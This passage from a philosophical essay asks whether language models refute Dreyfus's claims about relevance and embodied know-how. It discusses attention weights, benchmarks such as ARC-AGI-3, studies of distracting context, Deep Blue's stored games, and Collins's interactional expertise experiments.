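| Token | Query times key | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight |
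|---|---|---|---|---|
| caught | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| nurses | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| cold | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

The network adds up the three values in these proportions and uses the sum to update the list for "cold". Most of the sum comes from "caught", which moves "cold" towards its meaning as an illness.

If we replace "caught" with "were", and "were" has a scaled score of only 0.5, the weights become 0.31 for "were", 0.51 for "nurses" and 0.19 for "cold" itself. The score for "nurses" is still 1, but its weight has doubled because "were" scores lower than "caught" did.

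The network learned in training that "caught" matters to "cold", without anyone writing a rule for it. It produces queries and keys by multiplying each token's list by further tables of numbers, which training sets by gradually reducing errors. A transformer also runs many attention calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own tables and so its own learned standard of relevance. It repeats this process through many layers. By the second layer, the list for "caught" already contains information from "nurses", so the scores there depend on more than single words.

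A chart of attention weights does not reliably show which words determined an answer. Between rounds of attention, each token's list of numbers goes through other calculations that also contribute to what the model can do. A token can also receive a high weight but contribute little if the numbers in its value are close to zero.

### The case for refutation

Dreyfus's regress of frames began with a program that had to recognise a situation before it could look up what mattered there. A transformer calculates what each word contributes to the words after it without first identifying the kind of situation the text describes, and it has no stored frame for a situation such as a power cut.

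A language model resembles Dennett's robot R2D1 in one respect, since it processes everything in its input, including what turns out not to matter. In a standard transformer, each attention head calculates 500,500 scores for a text of 1,000 tokens, and about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. R2D1 ran out of time listing implications to ignore, but each of these scores takes only a short multiplication, and the hardware does vast numbers of them at once. The model does not search its general knowledge this way, because what it learned in training is spread over the same numbers that turn every input into an output, rather than stored as a list of facts it could go through.

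This suggests a simple argument against the relevance claim. Language models run on digital computers, and nobody has given them a body, or the model of a human body and brain that Dreyfus thought a program would need. If they keep track of what matters across open-ended topics, the claim is false. They even seem suited to the case that gave Dreyfus's account the most trouble. If someone tells a language model that a horse is allergic to goldenrod, and later mentions that yellow flowers line the track, they can reasonably hope it will connect the two.

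Dreyfus showed with the programs of the 1960s that a few impressive examples prove little, so the argument depends on how well language models do in tests.

### Mimosa, museums and moving boxes

Oka's question about a walk to the library also included a small change in what was relevant. One of the ten events it listed is a train delay, which does not matter to somebody going to the library on foot. The prompt then adds that the path by the café has closed and that the user wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the delay now matters.

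Oka put this question to 13 models, five times each. Answers could earn up to 60 points for qualities such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the change. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, and the three other commercial models averaged between 41.0 and 47.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28.0, and one scored 0 every time. A second task concerned the symbol grounding problem, which is how symbols come to mean anything to a system that only manipulates them. Oka described an invented object, a "kluben", as warm, soft, elastic and able to absorb light, and asked the models for a story about it and an account of its inner traits. On this task o3 averaged 56.6.

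These figures are weak evidence. The only grader was ChatGPT-4o, itself one of the models tested, and Oka had no human answers for comparison. Both parts of the library question came in the same prompt, so no model had to notice a change in the middle of a task. Answers to the kluben question earned points for creativity and style, which a model could show without any link between the word and a thing.

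Language models have done less well on more old-fashioned tests. *ProRAC* (2025) examined how they reason about actions and related their errors to the frame problem and to two related problems, working out an action's indirect effects and listing everything that must hold before an action can succeed. The models included DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, which newer ones have since overtaken. Still, a model could be poor at keeping track of many boxes as people move them around but good at seeing that mimosa in bloom has no bearing on a walk, and the second ability is closer to what Dreyfus had in mind.

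### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of whether a machine can find out for itself what matters. It consists of 135 small video games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) explains in *ARC-AGI-3* that nobody tells the player what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. The models learn from their prompt only that they are playing a game and that the goal is to win. The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level.

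The score rewards finishing levels in few moves. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a fairly good human player needed by the number the machine needed, and squares the result. A machine that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game, a machine that matched the human player on the first level but finished no others would score 1/15, or 6.7%. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, so it must have got stuck near the start of most games.

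By July 2026 a newer model did better, though on the foundation's 25 published games, which are easier than the ones it uses for official scores. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol averages 13.3% on these games by itself and 85.1% with a harness, which is software that engineers build around a model to help it play. A machine that finished every level with 8% more moves than the human player would score about 85%. The foundation does not accept scores reached with such a harness as official.

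A defender of Dreyfus can object that these games are micro-worlds. Everything relevant in them can be shown in 16 colours, nothing happens between the player's turns, and no outside event can become relevant. The designers also left out language, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and so left out most of what Dreyfus meant by significance.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988) distinguishes a *universe* from a *world*, which makes this objection more precise. A universe is a set of interrelated facts. A world, such as the world of business or the theatre, is a body of objects, purposes and skills that make sense together because of what people care about. Each of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3 is a universe in this sense, because it is a computer program with a complete set of rules for the player to discover. The Dreyfus brothers doubted that everyday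 life has such rules.

The objection is fair, but it applies less to the games behind the official scores than it did to Pengi. Pengi's programmers knew the penguin game and decided what the program should respond to, whereas the foundation does not publish the games it uses for official scores. Anyone can study the 25 public games beforehand, so the 85.1% is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games. Developers may still have trained their models on many games similar to the unpublished ones. The foundation suspects that this happened with earlier versions of its test, because a Gemini 3 model used the correct colour code for the puzzles although its prompt did not contain one.

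Engineers can also supply part of the skill through the harness. The harness in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* has its own memory and makes the model predict the result of each batch of moves. In 22 of the 25 games, agents in this system wrote and kept a program that modelled the game. This method is well suited to settings with exact rules, but it is not clear how it would help a teacher who smells smoke.

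A harness that works for one game may also be useless for another. The ARC Prize Foundation found that one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a particular game and left it at 0.0% on a second. The foundation inferred that the model could make out the grid well enough, since it needed only the right strategy in the first game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues instead that perception rather than planning determines results on the benchmark. This would fit Dreyfus's view better, because he thought that relevance is mostly a matter of how things look to a skilled person, who sees a wall without having to work out which of 4,096 coloured cells form it.

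### Red herrings and long documents

Recognising what matters also means ignoring what doesn't. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes an experiment in which 38 models were given 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Models that reason step by step by default were more accurate overall, but the red herring lowered their accuracy as much as it did for models that cannot reason this way. One might have expected the extra steps to give a model a chance to identify and ignore the irrelevant passage.

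*Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that models became less accurate and reasoned at greater length the more closely a distracting passage resembled the question. Longer distracting passages did not lengthen the reasoning. The paper concludes that the models mistook similar material for useful material. This would be a serious weakness in the clinic, where resemblance is a poor guide to relevance. A notice about a school sports day may determine who can move the vaccine stock on Saturday, while an old e-mail about another clinic's vaccine refrigerator may be irrelevant.

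Longer input can hurt a model's performance even without distractions. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on four tasks and reports that performance fell as the input grew, even when a model could retrieve everything it needed. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed problems after long passages from Shakespeare's plays and reports that irrelevant context shortens a model's reasoning.

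One possible reason for such effects is that the softmax formula never gives a token a weight of exactly zero, so tiny weights on irrelevant tokens can add up. Suppose one relevant token has a scaled score of 5 and all the others have 0. Among 100 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one gets *e*⁵ / (*e*⁵ + 100), or about 60% of the weight. Among 10,000, it gets about 1.5%. Training can counteract this by widening the gaps between scores, so it is not a fixed limit. The actual failures may have other causes.

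Models also differ in how well they cope with length. *FronTalk* (2026), which tested them in long conversations about building web pages, found that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro coped fairly well as the conversations grew, while Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 got much worse in later turns. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context can flip individual answers while overall accuracy hardly changes, so average scores can hide some of these changes.

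None of this is enough by itself to defend Dreyfus's claim about relevance. Examiners use red herrings because they mislead students, and people also find a plausible distraction harder to ignore than an absurd one. To support Dreyfus, a study would have to give people the same material and show that the models make more mistakes than people do.

### What never reaches the model

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Attention works on the tokens inside the window, and anything outside it can affect the answer only if the network learned it in training. A critic can therefore say that the hardest part of the relevance problem is solved before the model starts, because a person or some ordinary software has already chosen which e-mails and readings to include.

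This is a good objection when somebody asks a model a single question. It applies less to an agent, which can search the mailbox or look up the weather. But the agent has to decide what to search for, which is the problem of thinking to look up "banana" and "mandolin" together. Attention can't rank documents the agent hasn't retrieved, so if the agent searches sensibly, that is because of what the network learned in training about which things tend to go wrong.

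People have a similar limit, since the nurse cannot respond to a notice that never reached her. But she has known the clinic for years, while an agent may have to work from notes once its record no longer fits in its context window. Tests that last a few minutes cannot show how much difference that makes.

### Dreyfus on neural networks

Dreyfus's defenders can also say that language models are not the kind of machine he attacked. He and his brother had already made this argument about neural networks in 1988, when networks were becoming popular again. Frank Rosenblatt had built early ones, called perceptrons, in the 1950s. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that the simplest kind, with a single layer, could not do certain tasks without becoming impractically large, and most researchers took this to count against networks in general. The Dreyfus brothers thought the field had abandoned Rosenblatt's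 approach too early.

The Dreyfus brothers liked neural networks because a network can learn a skill without anyone having a theory of it. A defender of symbolic AI might reply that each unit in a trained network must detect some feature, so the network does contain a theory. The brothers answered that one can always invent a name for whatever a unit detects, but the same unit may detect something else after the network learns one more example. These features are therefore not the fixed elements that symbolic AI researchers were looking for. The brothers wrote that networks might show that "Heidegger, later Wittgenstein, and Rosenblatt were right" about intelligent behaviour.

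The success of language models therefore favours the rules claim, if it bears on that claim at all. Engineers spent decades trying to write down common sense, and made much more progress after they gave up that approach. But this defence does not extend to the relevance claim, which covers any system without embodied know-how. The brothers were also far from confident that networks would work, and thought the approach might only be getting "a deserved chance to fail".

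The Dreyfus brothers' main worry was that a network would generalise differently from people. Somebody asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 may say 8, because each number is double the last, or 7, because the gaps grow by one. Most people share a sense of which continuations are reasonable, but a network's generalisations need not match it. If engineers train a network on photographs of good and spoiled vials, and all the spoiled ones happen to lie on a steel tray, the network may learn to detect trays. The brothers pointed out that such a result is not strictly a failure to generalise, since the network had all along been learning a different pattern that the examples shared.

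A designer can prevent such surprises by limiting in advance which generalisations the network can make. But the brothers argued that the intelligence is then the designer's, and that the network will not adapt to a context the designer did not foresee. They suggested that a network might need the size, structure and initial connections of a human brain to generalise as people do. To learn humanlike associations from its own experience, it would also need human needs and emotions and a humanlike body that could be hurt.

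Schuering and Schmid report in *What Can Computers Do Now?* (2024) that Dreyfus, in his 1992 book, also criticised systems that learn from data for emulating understanding without having it. They say he pointed out there that people select and label the data, so human mistakes can enter before training starts. They conclude that recent AI has come closer to disproving Dreyfus but has not completely done so.

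The worry about generalisation was reasonable, and part of it has come true. A model that solves one unfamiliar game and cannot start another, or gives too much weight to a passage because it resembles the question, may well be generalising in a way that people do not. But the Dreyfus brothers considered only networks whose trainers specify the right associations and networks that learn from their own experience. A language model is neither, since it learns from an enormous record of what people have written. It seems to have acquired much of the human sense of a reasonable continuation from that record, without a human brain or body. This makes it very hard to maintain the strongest form of the relevance claim, that a program without embodied know-how can cope only in micro-worlds. It is still an open question whether such a program makes more mistakes than people do in unfamiliar situations,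 as a weaker form of the claim holds.

### Whether anyone can formalise relevance

Some current writers defend a more ambitious position, that no algorithm could recognise what matters in the way living things do. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, contrast the large world organisms live in with the small worlds of algorithms, where somebody has defined every problem in advance. An organism must first turn its unclear situation into a definite problem. They call this ability relevance realization and attribute it to all organisms, including bacteria.

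They give several reasons for thinking that nobody can fully formalise it:

- The features that might be relevant in the large world do not form a definite set, so nobody can list them beforehand.
- Relevant features have no property in common across all situations, just as no single trait makes an animal fit in every environment.
- Anyone who treats the choice of features as an optimisation problem has to set the limits of that problem, which is another optimisation problem, and so on.

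The first two reasons count against a written theory of relevance, but the makers of a trained network never list the relevant features or state what they share. The third is close to Dreyfus's regress of frames, and that regress stops if a system can respond to what matters without first solving the separate problem of what to consider. Jaeger and colleagues reply that engineers always supply a frame, even if only implicitly. This is true of language models, since engineers chose to have the network work on tokens and learn by predicting the next one. But almost any problem people can describe in writing fits inside that frame, so it is odd to call the result a small world.

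They also appeal to Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. They argue that if even mathematics cannot be completely formalised, there is little reason to expect that the large world can be. The comparison is suggestive but weak. Gödel's theorems concern proof and do not show that people can do what a formal system cannot. A machine also does not need to capture relevance completely to judge it as well as a nurse, who does not capture it completely either.

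It is unclear what Jaeger and colleagues would accept as evidence against their view. They allow that algorithms can "mimic" or "emulate" relevance realization and deny only that an algorithm could capture all of it. Their view is therefore compatible with an agent that looks after the clinic faultlessly for ten years. They also say that algorithms cannot solve problems that nobody has coded into them "explicitly or implicitly", but once a machine has solved a problem, one can always say that its training implicitly contained the solution.

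Their deeper reason is that relevance depends on having goals of one's own, which they think only living things have. According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, they conclude that artificial systems lack genuine cognition because those systems have no problem of relevance to solve. They might reconsider if somebody built a machine that ran on an algorithm and also produced and repaired itself as a cell does. Even if their view is right about life, it does not predict that a language model will overlook the power cut, so it does not support the relevance claim, which is about how well a system copes.

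### Calculating relevance without caring

*The Metaphysics We Train* gives up the prediction of failure and grants that the engineering works. It argues that when the machine performs a task, attention reduces relevance to closeness between lists of numbers. In the paper's worked example, "caught" receives a weight of 0.67 whether or not any nurse is ill, and nothing is at stake for the network if the weight is wrong.

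The paper also objects that softmax puts everything on one scale, so more attention to one word always means less to another. It suggests that people sometimes face choices that cannot be compared on a single scale. A model can represent 60% confidence in one interpretation and 40% in another, but it cannot recognise that a situation calls for commitment instead of a probability.

This argument seems to confuse how a system works inside with what it can represent. A nerve cell also combines its inputs into a single level of activity, yet people, whose brains are made of such cells, still regard a friendship and a salary as incomparable. The point about having nothing to lose is stronger, but it concerns whether the machine cares, and a machine might identify what matters to people without caring about it.

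Unlike Jaeger and colleagues, the paper commits to some limitations, claiming that systems without care cannot recognise category errors, challenge their own goals or question whether optimising is the right approach. To test this, suppose the clinic's manager tells the agent to make vaccine storage as cheap as possible, which the agent could do by throwing the vaccines away. If agents regularly objected to such instructions, in varied cases and without a hint, that would be evidence against the paper's explanation. Its defenders could still attribute each objection to optimisation, but their explanation would then no longer account for any limitation.

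Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) make more specific predictions from similar premises in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that a transformer relates words only to other words and has no grasp of time, use or consequence, so it will inevitably produce fluent falsehoods. They predict that if a prompt states that Aristotle learned from Galileo, who was born almost nineteen centuries after Aristotle's death, a model may explain the influence. They also predict that if a man spills coffee on a remote control and the television later fails to turn on, a model will often miss the connection between the two events.

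They admit that the best current models are less likely to make the first mistake, but they attribute this to added checks that hide the limit without removing it. This approach counts mistakes as evidence of what transformers really are but dismisses correct answers as the result of covering it up. They do propose benchmarks, which would be a fairer test if they agreed to count good results as well as bad ones. They also argue that a transformer can never decline to answer because it must always produce another token, which is plainly too hasty, since "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other.

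Dreyfus did not protect his own view in this way. He documented failed programs for more than forty years, and he and his brother wrote that the rationalist tradition behind symbolic AI had been "put to an empirical test, and it had failed". If he could cite those failures as evidence, successes must count against his view. The strongest evidence against it would be a months-long trial in which agents and people did the same open-ended job, important facts came up unannounced and in unfamiliar forms, and the agents missed no more of them than the people did.

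## Know-how learned from human text

If agents did well in such a trial, an admirer of Dreyfus could still ask where they got their competence. People with bodies wrote most of what language models learn from. A plumber who explains on an online forum how she stopped a leak may not state any general rule about leaks, but she could write the post only because she can do the job. A network can learn from millions of posts like hers. Recorded know-how means text or other records of skilled human activity that a machine can learn from without anyone having put the skill into rules.

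Some philosophers conclude that Dreyfus was right about human skill, but that language models avoid his argument because they now benefit from that skill in a way he did not consider. Martin and Williams (2025) argue for this view in *What ChatGPT still can’t do (but we might do with it)* by returning to his writing on chess.

### Three ways to play chess

Dreyfus reported that an early chess program had lost to a ten-year-old. People later retold this as a prediction that no computer would ever beat a child of that age, but Martin and Williams could not find this prediction in the RAND paper. Dreyfus did lose to a program at MIT in 1967. Thirty years later, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next day, Dreyfus said on television that he had always held that computers could in principle play world-champion chess.

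Dreyfus's 1965 paper partly supports him. He says there that a digital computer can in principle always solve a problem if the data and rules are explicit, as in chess. But he also lists chess among "uncomputable games", meaning that no computer could master it in practice. Martin and Williams reconstruct his reasoning as a process of elimination.

One way to play chess perfectly is to follow every possible game to its end. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that there are at least 10¹²⁰ games. A machine that checked a billion a second would need more than 10¹⁰⁰ years to check them all.

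Another way is a mathematical shortcut, like the one for the game of nim. Two players take turns removing matches from several rows. A player may take as many as she likes, but only from one row, and whoever takes the last match wins. To find a winning move, she writes the number of matches in each row in binary and looks for a move that leaves an even number of 1s in every column. Suppose the rows have 3, 4 and 5 matches:

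| Matches in the row | In binary | After her move |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 001 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 | 101 |

The middle column starts with a single 1, so she takes two matches from the row of three. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and she can always make them all even again. A computer called Nimrod played this way in 1951 without looking ahead, but nobody has found a similar shortcut for chess.

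The last of the three options was Shannon's own proposal, in which the program searches deeply but only among promising moves. It picks these out with rules of thumb from strong players, such as not giving up a queen for a pawn. Shannon noted that these rules hold only "other things being equal". Dreyfus rejected the proposal because he thought experts know when to break the rules but cannot put that knowledge into further rules, which is the rules claim applied to chess.

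### Deep Blue's grandmaster games

Deep Blue searched enormous numbers of positions, but its memory also held 700,000 grandmaster games. When a position matched one in a stored game, the program gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often chosen, that had led to wins or that commentators had marked. Sometimes a move's record was so good that Deep Blue played it without searching, which saved time for later in the game.

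Martin and Williams argue that this technique fits none of the three options. The programmers did not need a grandmaster to explain why a move was good. A record of actual games includes the exceptions that a rule of thumb leaves out, because it contains what a player did in each position. Martin and Williams call the stored games a "material sedimentation" of human intelligence, and think Dreyfus overlooked the possibility that a machine could draw on it directly.

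They are right that Dreyfus's list was incomplete, but Deep Blue is a less convincing example than they suggest, because its record of past games helped only when the same position had occurred before. Most positions after the opening are new. In those, Deep Blue relied on very fast search and a position-judging formula that its programmers had tuned with help from strong players. That is close to Shannon's proposal, so Dreyfus also underestimated an option he had considered.

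In 2017, the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess in another way, by playing against itself without using any human games. This works because the rules of chess determine who has won. No such rules determine whether someone has comforted a patient or run a shop well, so a machine cannot practise these things against itself in the same way. Records of what people have done therefore matter more outside games than in them.

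Martin and Williams extend their point to ChatGPT. They write that it would not be far wrong to call Deep Blue's stored games an early "large language model" in chess notation. Both systems draw on what skilled people did rather than on what they could explain about their skill.

Deep Blue looked up exact matches in its game records, whereas a language model has adjusted its weights to fit its training text, so it can respond to a question nobody has asked before. But every game in those records had a result, which helped Deep Blue separate good moves from bad ones. A forum post about fixing a boiler often ends before anyone finds out whether the boiler worked. Developers partly make up for this by training models on human ratings, although a rater may not know about boilers.

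Martin and Williams prefer to see ChatGPT as one part of an "extended-mind cyborg", a system that also includes the people who wrote and selected its training text and those who type the prompts. They say Dreyfus would have had to revise his critique to allow for such partnerships.

### How embodied life shapes text

Chess notation records every move of a game, but nobody writes down every movement of a plumber's hands, so it is less obvious why ordinary text should contain much know-how. Durt, Froese and Fuchs offer an explanation in *Large Language Models and the Patterns of Human Language Use*, drawing on the same philosophical tradition as Dreyfus.

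They reject the view that language is a formal system to which people attach meanings afterwards. People speak and write while doing other things, and over time their shared activities leave patterns in how they use words. For example, people write "careful, it's hot" about pans and soup, but hardly ever about pillows. Someone who knew only how often these words occur together would know something about what burns, because people who had burnt themselves helped create the pattern.

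Durt and colleagues compare a language to a glove. The movements of many hands have shaped it, and its shape now guides the next hand that goes in. When a language model produces text, they say, the glove moves under electronic control with no hand inside.

In one test, GPT-3, an early language model, was asked a question from a survey about the Covid pandemic, which was whether it had had any strange or unfamiliar experiences. It answered that it had been more anxious than usual and had intrusive thoughts about the virus. The model had not lived through a pandemic, but it could produce a typical answer because people describe such experiences in similar phrases.

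Durt and colleagues also discuss Dreyfus's remark that the hard part of common sense was knowing which facts were relevant in a given situation, not storing millions of them. They grant that, in a pragmatic sense of "knowing", language models often "seem to know which facts are relevant", and they see no reason to expect this ability to stop improving.

But Durt and colleagues deny that the models understand anything. They argue that if patterns in human language explain the output, nobody needs to assume that a mind produced it. They add that much of the apparent understanding comes from readers. A Google engineer concluded that the company's LaMDA model was sentient after it produced text about a deep fear of being switched off. Durt and colleagues point out that frightened computers are a cliché, familiar from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so a model that learned from human text could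 easily repeat it.

This is a good reason not to treat fluent talk about feelings as evidence of feelings, but a weaker reason to deny understanding in general. Durt and colleagues acknowledge that people often speak by recombining familiar phrases, which does not show that people never understand what they say. The point about readers also matters less once a model acts through tools. A traveller may not notice that a model's message about her trip leaves out the date, because she fills it in herself, but a booking system will reject a request with no date or book the wrong day. When a model's requests regularly have the right effects, readers filling in gaps cannot explain that success.

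### Madeleine and the talking lion

Long before language models, Dreyfus's critics asked whether someone could learn about a practice from talk alone. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat cited the case of Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. According to Sacks, she had been almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Lenat argued that she had learned about the world through conversation and that Dreyfus was therefore wrong to think that intelligence needs a humanlike body.

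Harry Collins, the sociologist who had criticised expert systems, agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but not about computers. In a 1996 review of Dreyfus's book, he discussed Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion if it talked. Lions do not sit on chairs, so a community of talking lions would not have our word "chair". But Collins thought that a lion cub brought up by people, if it could learn to talk, could learn to recognise chairs and talk about them as we do, even though its legs do not bend the right way to sit on one.

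*Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (Collins 2004) distinguishes two theses. The social thesis is that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. The individual thesis is that each member needs such a body to learn the language. Collins accepted the social thesis and rejected the individual one. He still denied that computers could be intelligent, because he thought they could not become members of a community.

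He called the ability Madeleine had acquired interactional expertise. It is fluency in the language of a practice, which someone can gain through long conversation with practitioners without taking part. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, stress that talking about a practice doesn't teach anyone to do it, but they claim it can teach a person to understand the practice well enough to make sound technical judgements about it. They think managers of technical projects often rely on this kind of expertise.

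Collins and Evans also defend a stronger hypothesis, that someone with enough interactional expertise could in principle do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a bold conjecture and admit that Madeleine is not reliable evidence for it, since Sacks was writing for another purpose. They have better evidence from experiments in which people pretend to belong to a group while a real member of that group questions them. Blind people were much better at pretending to be sighted than sighted people were at pretending to be blind, although Collins and Evans had expected the blind people to fail. They explain that blind people spend their lives in conversation with sighted people, while few sighted people spend much time talking with the blind.

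### A sociologist among physicists

Collins also tested himself. From the mid-1990s, he had spent about ten years attending conferences and dinners with physicists who study gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. He could not do their calculations or help build their detectors, but he found he could join in their technical arguments.

*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes the test. A specialist wrote seven questions, which were answered by Collins and, separately, by a second specialist. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers with the names removed, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven said they could not tell which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

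The conditions helped him. Collins and Evans report that the questions excluded mathematics and personal matters, and that somebody edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. There were also only nine judges, and most of them made no choice. Still, these specialists would probably have noticed if he had not understood the subject.

Collins repeated the test in 2015, when he had been seeing much less of the physicists, and added comparison groups. Four specialists marked answers to eight new questions, for a maximum of 32 points. Three other gravitational-wave physicists averaged 27, and Collins scored 25. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. So general training in physics, including practical experience, helped much less in this test than years of talking with gravitational-wave physicists.

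The second test also showed that Collins's expertise was fading. One question was why engineers might build a detector underground. Collins gave a reason that physicists had accepted ten years earlier, to do with the weight of moving air. They had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground were the more serious problem. When he marked the physicists' answers, he at first thought they were all wrong.

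A follower of Dreyfus can accept both results, because Collins has an ordinary body and had handled objects all his life before he met any physicists. The tests show that talk can replace practice in one specialised field, but not whether it could replace bodily experience altogether.

### The reply by Selinger and Dreyfus

The philosophers who answered Collins focused on this gap. Selinger and Mix had already accused him of misunderstanding embodiment in *On interactional expertise* (2004). Philosophers on Dreyfus's side said that Madeleine, despite her disability, had a body with a front and a back that could give her a first sense of how people are placed among things.

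*Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007) presents the dispute in a four-part exchange. Selinger argued that children need a body to acquire language, and challenged Collins to show how an entity without one could become fluent in any language. Collins conceded that he had proved less about the body than he had thought, but replied that Selinger's argument still required only a "vestigial" body. He thought the interesting question was how much a person could learn as her body allowed her to do less. Dreyfus thought both had a point, but that Collins still missed how much bodily engagement contributes to full understanding.

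Selinger's challenge was strong in 2007, when nobody could point to an entity that had learned a language without having a front or back. A language model is now at least a partial answer, because it has neither and is fluent in written language. Selinger could reply that it produces fluent text without having learned a language in his sense, but he would then need a criterion other than fluency.

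Dreyfus's point about full understanding is harder to assess because it depends on what full understanding means. If sound judgement about a practice requires it, Collins's results count against him, at least in physics. If it is something that even excellent judgement does not show, language models cannot refute him by performing well, but lacking it is also no reason to expect them to perform badly.

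### Dense and thin records

If recorded know-how explains what language models can do, they should perform well where skilled people have left many detailed records of their work, even if the activity is very physical, and badly where such records are few. To test this, researchers would have to measure the records before they look at the model's performance. Otherwise anyone could explain a success afterwards by saying somebody must have written about it.

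*Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) shows how far a system's answers can follow the texts it works from. When asked about gravitational waves, ChatGPT 5.1 agreed with a specialist. A second system, which worked from ten papers by fringe scientists, answered just as fluently that the detected waves are real but are not ripples in spacetime.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that experts leave some of their most important knowledge out of the written record. Collins once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One of them praised its equations and figures, but none planned to follow it up. They had never heard of the author or the journal, and they recognised the style. Physicists learn whom to ignore largely through conversation within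 small groups, so a machine that reads only what they publish will have trouble learning this. In 2015 Collins and his colleagues found that screening software at a large physics archive had failed at a similar task, letting through a 1996 paper that physicists had considered not worth reading.

Collins and Thorne make a related claim about the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors and a host who knows where the prize is opens another door to show that it is not there. Switching to the remaining door then wins two times out of three. In 2023 ChatGPT failed on an altered version of this puzzle, but a year or so later language models could solve it. Collins and Thorne say this happened because people had written about the altered version in the meantime, or developers had corrected the answers by hand, and not because the models had become better at reasoning. They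 then devised another version, on which a panel of models and a panel of people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon solve that one too.

Their explanation is possible, but better reasoning in newer models would produce the same improvement. Their prediction that models will catch up can't distinguish the two explanations, since both lead to it. A better test would be to keep a new puzzle unpublished and give it to each new generation of models. If later models solved it, the reason could not be that they had learned from text about that puzzle.

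Collins and Thorne also describe a failure they call overshadowing, in which a familiar answer is so dominant in the record that a model gives it even when a small change to the question has made it absurd. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, a model might still advise switching doors if the doors were glass and the contestant had already picked the one with the car. This qualifies the prediction about dense records, because a dense record of one situation can cause mistakes in another that resembles it.

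In the vaccine example, this suggests that the agent should do well at the parts of the job that people have written about. Health authorities and manufacturers have published detailed advice on storing vaccines, so the agent should know what a power cut can do and why ice must not touch the vials. It might still go wrong if it followed the far more common advice on packing a cool box for a picnic, where food can sit against the ice. It should do worse with things the staff only tell one another in conversation, such as that the refrigerator door swings open unless somebody lifts it, or that the Saturday nurse does not read her e-mail before noon. Both facts are easy to put into words, and the agent could learn them by asking. The nurse could not explain in an e-mail her sense of how hard to push a carton, but the agent can leave the pushing to her. A robot that had to pack the box itself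 would need some other record of her skill, or practice of its own.

### Whether language models sidestep Dreyfus

With language models, developers have achieved the result the rules claim seemed to rule out, without contradicting its premises. Nobody has stated everyday know-how in full, but developers have found a way to do without such a statement.

The relevance claim is about whether a system without embodied know-how can cope. If a machine without a body can cope using recorded know-how, the claim is false as a claim about behaviour, not merely sidestepped, even though the know-how came from people with bodies. Likewise, Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their 1997 match, however much of the credit belongs to its programmers and the grandmasters whose games it stored.

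A defender of Dreyfus can answer that the machine does have embodied know-how, since it has borrowed ours. Collins and Thorne reach a similar conclusion when they say that the intelligence is in the humans. But this changes the claim to say that no system copes unless its know-how originally came from embodied beings. That claim resembles Collins's social thesis and may well be true of language models, but it gives no reason to expect them to miss anything. It is also much weaker than Dreyfus's demand that the program have a model of a humanlike body.

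Whether the know-how stays borrowed is also disputed. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* reports an argument by Budding (2025) that language models can acquire tacit knowledge of their own, in a technical sense from the philosopher Martin Davies. Roughly, a system has it if the same internal structure causes a whole family of its correct answers. Davies himself denied that neural networks meet this condition. If Budding is right, a model that has learned from the plumber's posts has more than a store of her phrases, and one could fairly call some of the know-how its own.

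The defender does better to question whether recorded know-how is enough. Open-ended situations are partly new, so no record covers them exactly, but often only the combination is new. Probably few people have written about a racehorse that is allergic to the flowers beside the track, but many have written about allergies, breathing and racing, and a language model can combine what it has learned about each. The relevance claim is more likely to hold when the parts themselves are unfamiliar, as with a new material or a machine nobody has used. A person can handle the material or try the machine, while a system that has only the record must guess from things that seem similar.

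Records also go out of date. Collins and Evans suggest that someone who knows a practice only through its language will lose that knowledge without regular contact with practitioners. Losing touch with the physicists led Collins to give an outdated reason for building a detector underground, even though he had a body. A language model trained on text from 2000 would probably have given the same reason. Language models therefore depend on people who continue to do the work and write about it.

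## Tests with real objects

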